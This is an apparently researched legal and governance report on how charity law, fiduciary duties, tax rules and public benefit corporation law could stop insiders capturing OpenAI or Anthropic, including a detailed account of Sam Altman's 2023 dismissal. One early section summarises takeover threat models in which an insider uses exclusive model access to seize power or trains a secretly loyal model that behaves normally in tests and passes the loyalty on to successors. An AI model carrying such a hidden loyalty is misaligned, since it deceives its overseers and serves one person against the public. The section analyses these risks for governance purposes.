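# Nonprofit control, charity law and public benefit corporations as legal limits on insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic

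## What insiders could take, and the law that might stop them

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and both have legal structures that are rare among firms of their size. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. That charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation ("the nonprofit"), still controls OpenAI Group, the company that has run the business since October 2025. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. No charity controls it, but a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company elects part of its board.

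An AI lab's insiders are the founders, executives, directors and employees who have authority over it or privileged access to its systems. Any of them could try to divert its capabilities, its money or control of it to private ends. This problem is separate from the familiar worry that investors will press the company to put profit ahead of safety. Lawyers have no single word for it, so this report uses "capture". Whether the law would stop capture depends a good deal on what the insider is trying to take.

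### Money, control and private use

Taking money is the oldest form of capture. An executive might award himself excessive pay, borrow from the lab on favorable terms, or have it buy services from a company he owns. These transactions leave traces in the accounts, and a court can order the money returned. Most of the law described below developed in response to this kind of taking.

An insider can also take control of the company by filling the board with allies, rewriting the charter or acquiring the shares that carry the deciding votes. The company keeps its assets, so any harm comes from what the new controller does later.

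Private use of an unreleased model is harder to classify. Labs train and test their models before releasing them, and during that time only a few people can run them. An insider could use such a model to trade stocks for himself, break into a rival's network or help a political campaign, without taking the model itself.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case for worrying about private use. It examines how one person or a very small group might use advanced AI to seize power over a country. The argument starts from the fact that seizures of power have needed cooperation. A general needs soldiers who will follow him, a president who means to outstay his term needs officials to carry out his orders, and these people can refuse. If AI systems can do their work, refusing no longer stops the takeover, and power passes to whoever directs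 the systems.

Two of the routes they describe involve an AI lab. Under exclusive access, only a few senior people can use systems that outperform humans at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and they use them to gain more power before anyone else has a comparable system. Under secret loyalty, an insider trains a model to behave normally in every test while secretly serving him. Governments and armies might then install it themselves. If the model also helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

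Several steps in this forecast are open to doubt. A rival lab a few months behind would shrink the advantage of exclusive access. Running a large model at scale takes a great deal of computing power, which colleagues might notice was missing, and a planted loyalty would have to survive later training and the scrutiny of people looking for it. But the legal difficulty arises even in a much more modest version. Courts are used to asking what the company lost, but an insider could gain something of enormous value from a lab without taking any of its money or shares.

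### A corporation without owners

A charitable corporation has directors, officers and employees like any other company, but no owners. Nobody may take its profits or sell it, and its assets must serve the purpose in its charter. Lawyers often call such property a charitable trust, meaning that whoever holds it is legally required to use it for a stated charitable purpose.

The estate of Howard Hughes, the aviation and film magnate, tested the principle that a nonprofit has no owners. Hughes had founded a medical research institute in Delaware in 1953 and run it as its sole "Trustee", with power to appoint and remove its officers and to amend its charter. The charter forbade the institute to pay him dividends, lend him money or trade with him unless it gained financially, and on dissolution its assets had to go to similar charities. When he died without naming a successor, the administrator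 of his estate claimed the position. Chancellor Marvel (1979), in *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, rejected the claim because Hughes's powers, though total, were not property that his estate could inherit.

In 1978 the institute's executive committee, which two men allegedly controlled, purported to amend the charter, abolish the office of Trustee and give its authority to those two men and a third. Marvel did not have to decide whether that was lawful. But the episode shows that a charity is still vulnerable to people who try to take control through its offices, even though nobody can buy it.

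The people in those offices owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty for the purpose or the people they serve. Care means making informed decisions. Loyalty means keeping personal interests out of them. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, adds rules on who may sit on a charity's board. Chief Justice Guerrero (2023), in *Turner v. Victoria*, noted that a majority of the directors of a California charity may not be people whom it pays for other work, or their relatives. (California's name for such a charity, confusingly, is a "nonprofit public benefit corporation". It has nothing to do with the for-profit kind.)

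Because of the business judgment rule, courts enforce the duty of loyalty much more strictly than the duty of care. Suppose a lab's directors spend $5 billion on a data centre after months of study and expert advice, and demand then collapses. A court will not second-guess the decision, because the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in it. But if most of them owned the land, the deal would be self-dealing, a transaction in which a person who owes fiduciary duties has a personal interest on the other side. The directors would then generally have to prove that the deal was entirely fair to the company.

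Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit and both labs' companies are incorporated, gives directors particular latitude. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's official guide for lay readers, courts there find a breach of the duty of care only for gross negligence, and a company's charter may free its directors from paying damages even then. A charter may not free them from paying damages for disloyalty. An insider's lawyers will therefore want to present his actions as business judgments, and his opponents will look for a private interest behind them.

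### *Oberly v. Kirby*

Those rules apply to business corporations. Under trust law, which is stricter, a trustee can hardly do business with the trust at all. A charity resembles both a corporation and a trust, and Delaware's Supreme Court had to choose between the two standards in a dispute among the four grandchildren of a five-and-dime store magnate.

Justice Walsh's opinion for the full court in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) concerned the F.M. Kirby Foundation, a grant-making charity dating from 1931 whose "members" elected its directors. Four siblings were the directors, and one of them, Fred Kirby, was the only member. About 80% of the Foundation's assets were stock in Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired and in which all four siblings held large blocks of shares. In 1985 the Foundation swapped its Alleghany stock for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Every director who approved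 the swap therefore had a stake in the other party, and Delaware's attorney general, Charles Oberly, challenged it.

Oberly asked the court to apply trust law, but Walsh declined because the founder had chosen to endow a corporation, and with it the more flexible rules of corporate law. Those rules let a charity deal with its own directors if independent directors approve the transaction or a court finds it fair. Since the Kirby Foundation had no independent directors, the siblings had to prove both fair dealing and a fair price. They succeeded, although they had never sought an investment bank's opinion. Tax law was forcing the Foundation to sell, its lawyer had bargained for more than a month, and the market price he obtained was better than any other buyer was likely to pay.

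The choice of standard may not matter much. In a footnote, Walsh doubted that trust law would have produced a very different test, since a court can approve a trustee's interested transaction if it serves the beneficiaries. He also held a charity's directors to a "special duty", which ordinary directors do not owe, to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. An act that poses a clear threat to either is beyond the corporation's powers. Such an act is not binding even if independent directors approve it, though the attorney general would then have to prove the threat.

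The court was far more lenient about control. The Foundation's charter required at least three members, but Fred had served alone for eleven years. In 1984 he secretly appointed his wife and four children as members, and he told his siblings only in 1986. The siblings tried to undo the appointments by amending the bylaws, but Fred and his family removed them from the board and took their seats. Walsh found that Fred had plainly broken the charter by leaving the vacancies open, but that the challenge came too late because he had since filled them. Fred's secrecy did not breach a duty to his siblings, because he owed duties to the Foundation and none to them. The Foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million in his time. With no financial harm to the charity or financial gain to Fred, the court saw no ground for removing him.

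Read literally, the Kirby case leaves an insider free to entrench himself in a charity so long as he runs it well, but it does not go quite that far. The Kirby Foundation held investments and gave away the proceeds, which almost any competent person could have done. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to see that very powerful AI benefits humanity, and one could argue that a single person gaining unchecked control of such a charity is itself a clear threat to its purpose. Nobody made an argument like that to the court in 1991, and a judge who took the Kirby case at face value would first ask for evidence of harm.

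Walsh restated an older rule that a fiduciary who profits personally from confidential information is disloyal even if the charity loses nothing. A director who profited from trades guided by an unreleased model would probably break this rule, because what he learned from the model would be confidential. If he used the model to gain political influence, there might be no profit to recover, and his opponents would have to rely on the special duty instead.

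### The tax ban on private gain

Federal tax law adds a second set of limits on any charity that wants to keep its exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. It bans private inurement, which is an insider's gain from the charity's earnings or assets, and any amount is grounds for revoking the exemption. It also restricts private benefit, which includes gains by outsiders, but tolerates it when it is incidental to the charity's work. The IRS's *Inurement/private benefit*, a short notice, lists the charity's creator and the creator's family among those the charity must not serve.

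The Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) explains that tax law defines an insider by control or influence within the charity, whatever the person's title, and that even a close working relationship without formal employment can be enough. Personal use of a charity's assets is a standard example of a violation of the ban on private benefit. The government explained in the Federal Register (2008) that the forbidden benefit may be non-economic, and that it may arise even where the charity has paid no more than a reasonable price. On paper, then, an insider who used a charity's assets to gain power would breach the ban.

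The penalties are poorly suited to an insider who takes something other than money. Revoking the tax exemption punishes the charity, which is the victim. Congress therefore created a tax on the individual, but it depends on the money value of what he took. An insider of a public charity who receives $10 million too much owes 25% of the excess, or $2.5 million, and another 200%, or $20 million, if he does not repay the excess in time. A manager who knowingly took part owes 10% of the excess, up to $20,000 per transaction. The tax authorities would have to put a price on a month's secret use of an unreleased model before they could tax it, and influence over an election has no price.

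Private foundations, which draw their money from a few sources rather than from the public, face stricter rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that most dealings between a private foundation and its insiders are taxed, even when the foundation gets full value. Such a foundation also pays a penalty if it holds more than a small share of a business. This second rule forced the Kirbys to sell, and Walsh said it was meant to discourage people from using foundations to control for-profit companies. Whether a charity is classed as a private foundation therefore matters if its main asset is a stake in an AI company.

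These rules apply to charities. OpenAI's models are held by the company below the nonprofit, so the ban applies at most indirectly to an insider who misuses them, and it does not apply to Anthropic's insiders at all.

### The public benefit corporation

Each lab runs its business through a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Unlike a charity, a PBC has owners, who may take its profits and sell their shares.

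The balancing duty requires the directors of a PBC to consider interests beyond those of their own firm, which ordinary company law does not. A stockholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook, once argued that its directors should consider investors who also held shares in many other companies, since damage to the wider economy would hurt those investors too. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit because directors owe their duties to their own firm. But a duty to weigh several interests also gives a PBC's directors more ways to justify a decision, and the business judgment rule protects them when they have no conflict of interest.

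### Who may go to court

A duty is of little use unless someone can enforce it. Stockholders can sue in an ordinary company, but a charity has beneficiaries instead, and they usually lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court.

Marvel gave the traditional reasons when he turned away the Hughes estate. A charity's beneficiaries are a large and shifting class, and often none of them can prove that he personally will receive anything. If each could sue, the charity would spend its time and money on lawsuits. The problem is extreme for OpenAI's nonprofit, whose intended beneficiaries are all of humanity. According to CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, an open legal textbook, the donor to a charitable trust cannot enforce it either, unless the terms of the trust allow it.

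The state attorney general acts in their place, a role that descends from the English idea of the sovereign as father of the country. The legal scholar Evelyn Brody notes that every state's attorney general has this role, although a charity's assets do not belong to the government. The role carries real power in Delaware, where Walsh held that courts can remove a faithless charity director, especially if the people who elect that director are close to him.

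It also makes much depend on the attorney general's office. In the Kirby case the attorney general himself complained that beneficiaries should not have to rely on "the inclination and budget of a public official". Walsh replied that Delaware law had placed the burden on that office. He added that an attorney general who does not challenge an interested transaction in effect approves it on the beneficiaries' behalf. By that reasoning, an attorney general who never hears of a deal would approve it by default.

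California's statutes let more people sue over a breach of charitable trust, including the charity's directors and officers and anyone the attorney general authorises. In *Turner v. Victoria*, a director sued her four colleagues over a legal settlement, and at the next board election they nominated one another and left her out. The lower courts held that she lost her right to sue when she lost her seat. Guerrero, writing for the California Supreme Court, reversed them, partly because directors could otherwise end any such case by removing the person who brought it. She also repeated the court's long-standing view that enforcement by the attorney general alone is inadequate.

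### Four questions to ask of any structure

These rules suggest four questions to put to each arrangement at OpenAI and Anthropic, whatever the insider is after.

1. Whom does the duty bind? Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties, and in Delaware so does a charity's controlling member. An engineer who can copy a model answers mainly to his employment contract and to the general law on theft and trade secrets. It also matters whom the duty protects, because a director can be loyal to the company while the public suffers.

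2. Who can replace the decision-makers? Fred Kirby prevailed because the charter let him choose the members and the members choose the board. His siblings had a majority of the directors' votes, and it did them no good.

3. Who would find out? Kirby hid five appointments from his fellow directors for two years, on a board of four. A payment to an insider has to pass through the accounts. Private use of a model may leave nothing except computer logs, which the insider or his staff may control.

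4. Who can obtain a court order in time? A judge can grant a temporary order within days, but only to a person who has standing and enough evidence to justify it. Final rulings take far longer. Seven years passed between Kirby's secret appointments and the decision that upheld them, and in California the director who sued in 2017 waited until 2023 to learn that she was allowed to continue.

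## OpenAI's nonprofit board from the founding to the dismissal of Sam Altman, 2015 to 2023

Most of these questions came up at once in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. On paper, the directors had almost complete power over him under documents that OpenAI's founders had drawn up eight years earlier, while setting up a research charity with no products or investors.

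### A board that elected itself

OpenAI, Inc. was incorporated in Delaware on December 8, 2015, as a charity with no stock. Its certificate of incorporation appears in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general. The corporation's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and it was "not organized for the private gain of any person". No director or officer could ever benefit from its income or assets. If it dissolved, its remaining assets had to go to another charity or to a government.

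The founders also promised to seek to open-source the technology, or publish it for anyone to use, "when applicable". Open release would prevent insiders from having exclusive access to a model, but "when applicable" left the decision to the board. OpenAI later restated its purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticizes OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this statement of purpose alongside the ban on private gain.

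In 2016 the IRS classified OpenAI as a public charity, so the limit on business holdings that had forced the Kirbys to sell did not apply to it.

Under the bylaws of January 2016, the directors were the charity's only members, and nobody outside the board had a vote. (The certificate, however, provides for no members at all.) A majority of the directors could elect a new director or remove a sitting one without giving a reason, and the board could dismiss the chief executive at will.

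OpenAI's bylaws gave every director an equal vote on the board's composition, which prevented anyone from packing the board the way Fred Kirby had packed his family's foundation. But the board elected its own members, so if the chief executive's friends held most of the seats, no stockholder or outside member could vote them out. The bylaws also allowed the board to have only one director.

### The founders' quarrel over control

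According to a timeline OpenAI later published, the founders had realized by early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Four men were deciding OpenAI's future: Altman; Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who had provided most of the money; the engineer Greg Brockman; and the scientist Ilya Sutskever. They agreed to create a for-profit company that could raise more money, then fell out over who would run it. OpenAI says Musk asked for a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive.

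Brockman and Sutskever replied on September 20, 2017, in an email headed "Honest Thoughts". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes them telling Musk that the structure under discussion gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had assured them that he did not want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it mattered a great deal to him. In a longer extract in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a compilation of the founders' messages, they point out that Musk feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind. They shared the fear, and they thought it a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself if he chose to.

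They were wary of Altman as well. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the email in which they told him they had not been able to "fully trust" his judgements during the negotiation. They also asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals". Sutskever, who signed the email, was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman six years later.

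Altman gave a similar account of the quarrel in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's founding promises. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that he recalled a "particularly hair-raising moment" when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control after he died. Altman said Musk replied that it should perhaps pass to his children. The Delaware court had ruled out such inheritance of control at Howard Hughes's institute. It became possible at OpenAI only because the founders were now discussing a for-profit company, whose shares a person can bequeath.

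These accounts need some caution because OpenAI published many of the emails itself to answer Musk's claims, and Altman was defending his own position when he testified. But Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk years before any lawsuit, when they had little reason to invent a fear of one-man control.

The others refused Musk's terms. He suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla instead, and left the board in February 2018. The founders had more or less agreed that no single person should control AGI, but neither the certificate of incorporation nor the 2016 bylaws made this a rule.

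### The Charter of 2018

In its Charter, a short statement of principles published in 2018, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power". It declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and committed to minimizing conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

The Charter's language on undue concentration of power is as close as OpenAI's early documents come to a rule against insiders who want power rather than money. It was legally weak because a charity's purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, and the Charter was a separate statement that OpenAI could revise. OpenAI also did not explain how much concentration is undue, or who decides. An attorney general could still have cited the Charter as evidence of what the directors thought their purpose required, and a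 court might have given that some weight.

The Charter also contains an unusual promise, often called the stop-and-assist commitment. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If OpenAI's board had judged in 2023 that such a project was more likely than not to succeed by 2025, OpenAI would have had to stop competing, and its insiders would have lost whatever power and profit came from building AGI first.

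However, OpenAI was to make both judgements itself, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. It is hard to see who could have forced it to act. In April 2026 Altman published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compares with the Charter. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that they omit the stop-and-assist commitment. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026.

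### The capped-profit company

OpenAI needed investors, so in March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. In a limited partnership, a general partner makes the decisions, while limited partners contribute money or work and share in the returns without running the business. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the general partner, and investors and employees became limited partners.

The nonprofit then licensed its technology to the partnership in return for an interest in the partnership. OpenAI had stated in early documents that it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. In its tax filing for 2020, OpenAI said that it had used an independent appraisal to value the license and that a majority of its independent directors had approved the deal.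 These steps were prudent after the Kirby case, since several of the charity's insiders could gain from the partnership.

OpenAI (2019) announced that the partnership's main duty was to the aims of the Charter, and that every investor and employee had to sign an agreement putting the Charter first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. This gave the Charter a contractual force it had lacked as a statement of principles, although the nonprofit was the party most likely to enforce it. The cover sheet of the partnership agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and the agreement stated that the general partner had no duty to make profits for them.

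Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission. If the board had considered a $100 million payout to employees, for instance, a director with a stake could not have voted on it. Three of the eight directors in March 2019 (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for OpenAI. The restrictions did not cover a director's investment in another company that did business with OpenAI, which fell under the general law on self-dealing.

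Last, OpenAI capped the returns. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. If an investor put in $10 million and his share of the profits would have come to $1.5 billion without the cap, he would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $500 million. The nonprofit would receive nothing from his share if it came to $1 billion or less.

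The cap would cost a first-round investor nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history. OpenAI expected to become one, and predicted that success would create far more value than it owed to its investors and staff. It negotiated the cap separately with each limited partner and expected lower multiples in later rounds. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the October 2025 restructuring replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares.

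A cap on returns limits what insiders and investors can earn, but not what they can do with the technology. Employees of the original charity had a salary and no claim on its success. After forming the partnership, OpenAI recruited staff with what it called "startup-like equity", which gave employees who held it a personal stake in the survival of the business.

OpenAI also came to depend on outside money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 (Kahn, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, 2019), and its investment eventually reached $13 billion (Fortune, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, 2024). Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board.

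### The case against Altman

By November 2023 the board had shrunk from eight directors to six. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever still sat on it. The others were Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Altman's dismissal became possible because the board had shrunk. In an October 2025 deposition, partly preserved in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible earlier and he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession for unrelated reasons. One was Shivon Zilis, who left in 2023 after Musk launched a rival lab, xAI.

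Altman's allies also considered changing the board's membership. Brockman testified in 2026 that he had supported removing D'Angelo, or at least keeping him out of some decisions, after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. According to *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, an account of that testimony, he had also supported removing Toner. Sutskever himself had at one point told Altman that he favored removing her, after she published an article in October 2023 that praised Anthropic and criticized OpenAI. If either D'Angelo or Toner had left and the seat had stayed empty, the directors who wanted Altman out would have had only three votes out of five. A replacement friendly to Altman would have denied them a majority.

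Sutskever set out his complaints in a 52-page memo that the independent directors had requested. It opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent it only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

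Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her account with the colleagues it mentioned, and said under questioning that this "didn't occur" to him. He has not changed his view of the facts, but he now sees secondhand knowledge as a reason to investigate further.

On November 16 the four directors other than Altman and Brockman signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They also removed Altman and Brockman from the board.

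Under the 2016 bylaws, the board could act without a meeting only if every director signed, so Altman could have blocked his own dismissal by refusing to sign. But the directors were also the members, and a majority of the members could remove a director in writing. The other four directors could therefore have removed Altman and Brockman from the board first and then, as the whole remaining board, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Whether they relied on this route is uncertain. OpenAI had probably amended the bylaws by then, since it had eight directors in 2019 and the 2016 version allowed only seven.

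The board said on November 17 that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no details (Fortune, 2023). Two days later, the directors added that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

Fuller explanations took months or years to emerge. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). At the 2026 trial, she testified that there was no single cause and described a pattern of behavior that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and created "chaos" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026), though she described her own concerns as entirely about management. Altman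 disagreed with all of this and told the court that he was honest and trustworthy.

The witnesses against Altman agree on the main point, but they are less independent than they look because much of Sutskever's evidence came from Murati. The complaint about ChatGPT does not have this weakness, because the directors knew firsthand whether anyone had told them about it.

A lack of candor is a serious complaint against the chief executive of a charity like this one, even if he has taken nothing for himself. The nonprofit's directors were mostly part-time outsiders who depended on Altman and his staff to tell them what the company was doing. If he misled them, they could not have known whether any other safeguard was working.

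### Five days in November

Brockman, who had lost his board seat and chairmanship, resigned as president. The remaining directors then met OpenAI's executives, who warned that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine agreeing with her in some extreme circumstances, but he was sure that these were not among them.

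Toner's remark became notorious, but it was defensible as a statement of charity law. The nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, and its directors had no duty to keep a business alive for its own sake. However, the special duty from the Kirby case extends to a charity's assets, and the company was by far the nonprofit's most valuable asset. Directors who let it collapse would have needed a good explanation of how the collapse served humanity. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison 2023) reports that a lawyer for the company pressed Toner during the crisis, which she later called an intimidation tactic.

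Over the weekend the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of the combined company. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. He strongly opposed the merger, while the other directors were more receptive. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. OpenAI had already cited its Charter in 2019 as a reason to be willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization", even if investors received nothing.

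The board stood by its decision on Sunday, November 19, and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a technology executive from outside OpenAI. By then Murati was working for Altman's return. In texts that night, she told him that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". Her texts are the best evidence that some directors were worried about who would control the technology itself, though they paraphrase the directors and were written during the dispute.

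On Monday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department (Good Morning America, 2024). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Murati's signature was first, and Sutskever signed too. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, he later explained that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

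Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. Employees who resign in protest usually lose their jobs, colleagues and project, but OpenAI's staff could leave together and continue their work under Altman at a company that could afford the computing power. If they had left, the directors would have kept the charity, its models and its contracts, with hardly any staff to use them.

It is harder to establish how much equity influenced the employees. Their shares in OpenAI would have lost most of their value if most of the staff left, so each new signature gave the remaining employees another reason to want the board to yield. Some undoubtedly had a great deal of money at stake. Sutskever's holding was worth about $5 billion by November 2025, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), though he testified that he had not been worried about losing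 it. The employees' letter was about the mission and the board's conduct. Employees could have sincerely cared about the mission and also wanted to protect their equity, and the testimony does not show how much each motive mattered.

On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman, with Sutskever voting in favor. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo kept his and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman got his job back without needing a court order, but he did not regain his seat on the board.

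### The WilmerHale review

In December a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement had accurately given its reasons for dismissing Altman. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The directors had believed that removing Altman would ease management problems, and they did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. They acted quickly and did not warn important people, make a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that the decision was within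 the board's "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

That last phrase means little legally, though it reads like an acquittal and OpenAI's leaders treated it as support for Altman. If the chief executive serves at the board's pleasure, the directors can remove him even when his conduct doesn't mandate it. They need only an honest belief that the organization would be better off without him. According to O'Brien and Hadero, Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith.

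A court would probably have upheld the dismissal too. The board's weak point was that it did not conduct a full inquiry, but this would hardly have been gross negligence, since the directors had at least requested and read a long memo.

The evidence on how far to trust the review is mixed. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back, and OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI released only a summary of WilmerHale's report. But the summary includes findings awkward for both sides, and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence. Outsiders would most like to check the finding on safety, because it is hard to reconcile with Murati's text about Altman and AGI.

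Altman rejoined the board on the day of the announcement, and three new directors joined with him. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

### Why the dismissal failed

Did the directors lose because they handled the dismissal badly, or would they have lost anyway?

There is plenty of evidence that the directors handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever, who had wanted it for a year, called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. The directors accused Altman of a lack of candor but gave no example in their statement, so employees had to guess at the reason or assume there was none. They also chose Murati as interim chief executive without making sure of her support. Toner complained that Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did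 not realize that "she was the wind". That may well be true, but the directors could have found this out before they acted.

On this view, the removal power was sound, and a more competent board could have made Altman's dismissal last. But some of the board's mistakes were hard to avoid. To investigate properly, the directors would have had to question people who worked for Altman, and he might have found out. He and Brockman were still on the board and could vote on its membership, and Brockman had already favored removing two of the three independent directors. Keeping their plans secret protected the four directors before the vote, but it also meant they had no allies afterward.

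Better preparation probably would not have been enough. Charity law does not oblige employees to keep working for a charity or prevent a wealthy partner from hiring them all. The founders had written rules to keep financial interests out of the boardroom, and they mostly worked, since three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman were independent of the company. The pressure that changed the outcome came from people who had no vote on the board. A careful explanation might have kept some researchers on the board's side, perhaps enough to keep the company running, but the rest could still have accepted Microsoft's offer.

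The leverage of staff and investors therefore seems to have mattered more than the board's mistakes, though the mistakes made that leverage much easier to use. An insider caught in open theft would be in a weaker position than Altman was. Colleagues would be less willing to threaten to quit for him, and a company like Microsoft would be more reluctant to hire him. But the board would first need proof, which would probably have to come from people who reported to him. In 2023 most of the screenshots came from Murati, and by Monday her name was first on the letter demanding his return.

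## Anthropic's public benefit corporation and its trust, 2021 to 2025

While OpenAI's directors were trying to remove Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to a May 2024 TIME article on Anthropic's structure. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's Charter. Their experience at OpenAI had made them want a different structure.

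Anthropic's founders chose a structure closer to an ordinary company's than OpenAI's is, in which investors own shares and elect some of the directors. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, and in 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was to elect a growing share of the board.

### The balancing duty

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* contains all of the state's special law on PBCs, in eight short sections (361 to 368). Otherwise, a PBC follows the same rules as any other Delaware corporation. Its certificate of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit. This can be almost any good effect, including an artistic or religious one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders.

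In its 2021 certificate of incorporation, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic committed to developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer instead to "the long term benefit of humanity". Neither wording mentions the concentration of power, which OpenAI's Charter did address, but a court could fairly conclude that humanity does not benefit when one executive takes a lab's technology for himself.

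Section 365 requires directors to balance the interests of stockholders, the people affected by the company's conduct and the stated public benefit. It does not rank the three or explain how to weigh them. For example, if testing a model for three more months would cost Anthropic $2 billion in sales, its directors could lawfully wait or release the model, so long as they had considered all three interests. A director's own wish for money or power is not one of the three, so a director could not justify a colleague's private use of a model as balancing unless that use also served someone else.

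Israel told TIME that PBC status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". This understates the text, because "shall" makes balancing compulsory, but it describes fairly well what a court would enforce. Under Section 365, directors also owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the public benefit or the effects of the company's conduct on them. Directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. A balancing decision satisfies those duties if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something every sensible person would reject.

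Directors who own stock have further protection. Under a 2020 Delaware amendment, a director's shareholding does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision (Micheletti, 2020, *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations*). Without that rule, a founder with billions of dollars in stock might have had a conflict whenever profit and safety called for different decisions. The statute adds that a director without a conflict who fails to balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter can therefore free such a director from paying damages.

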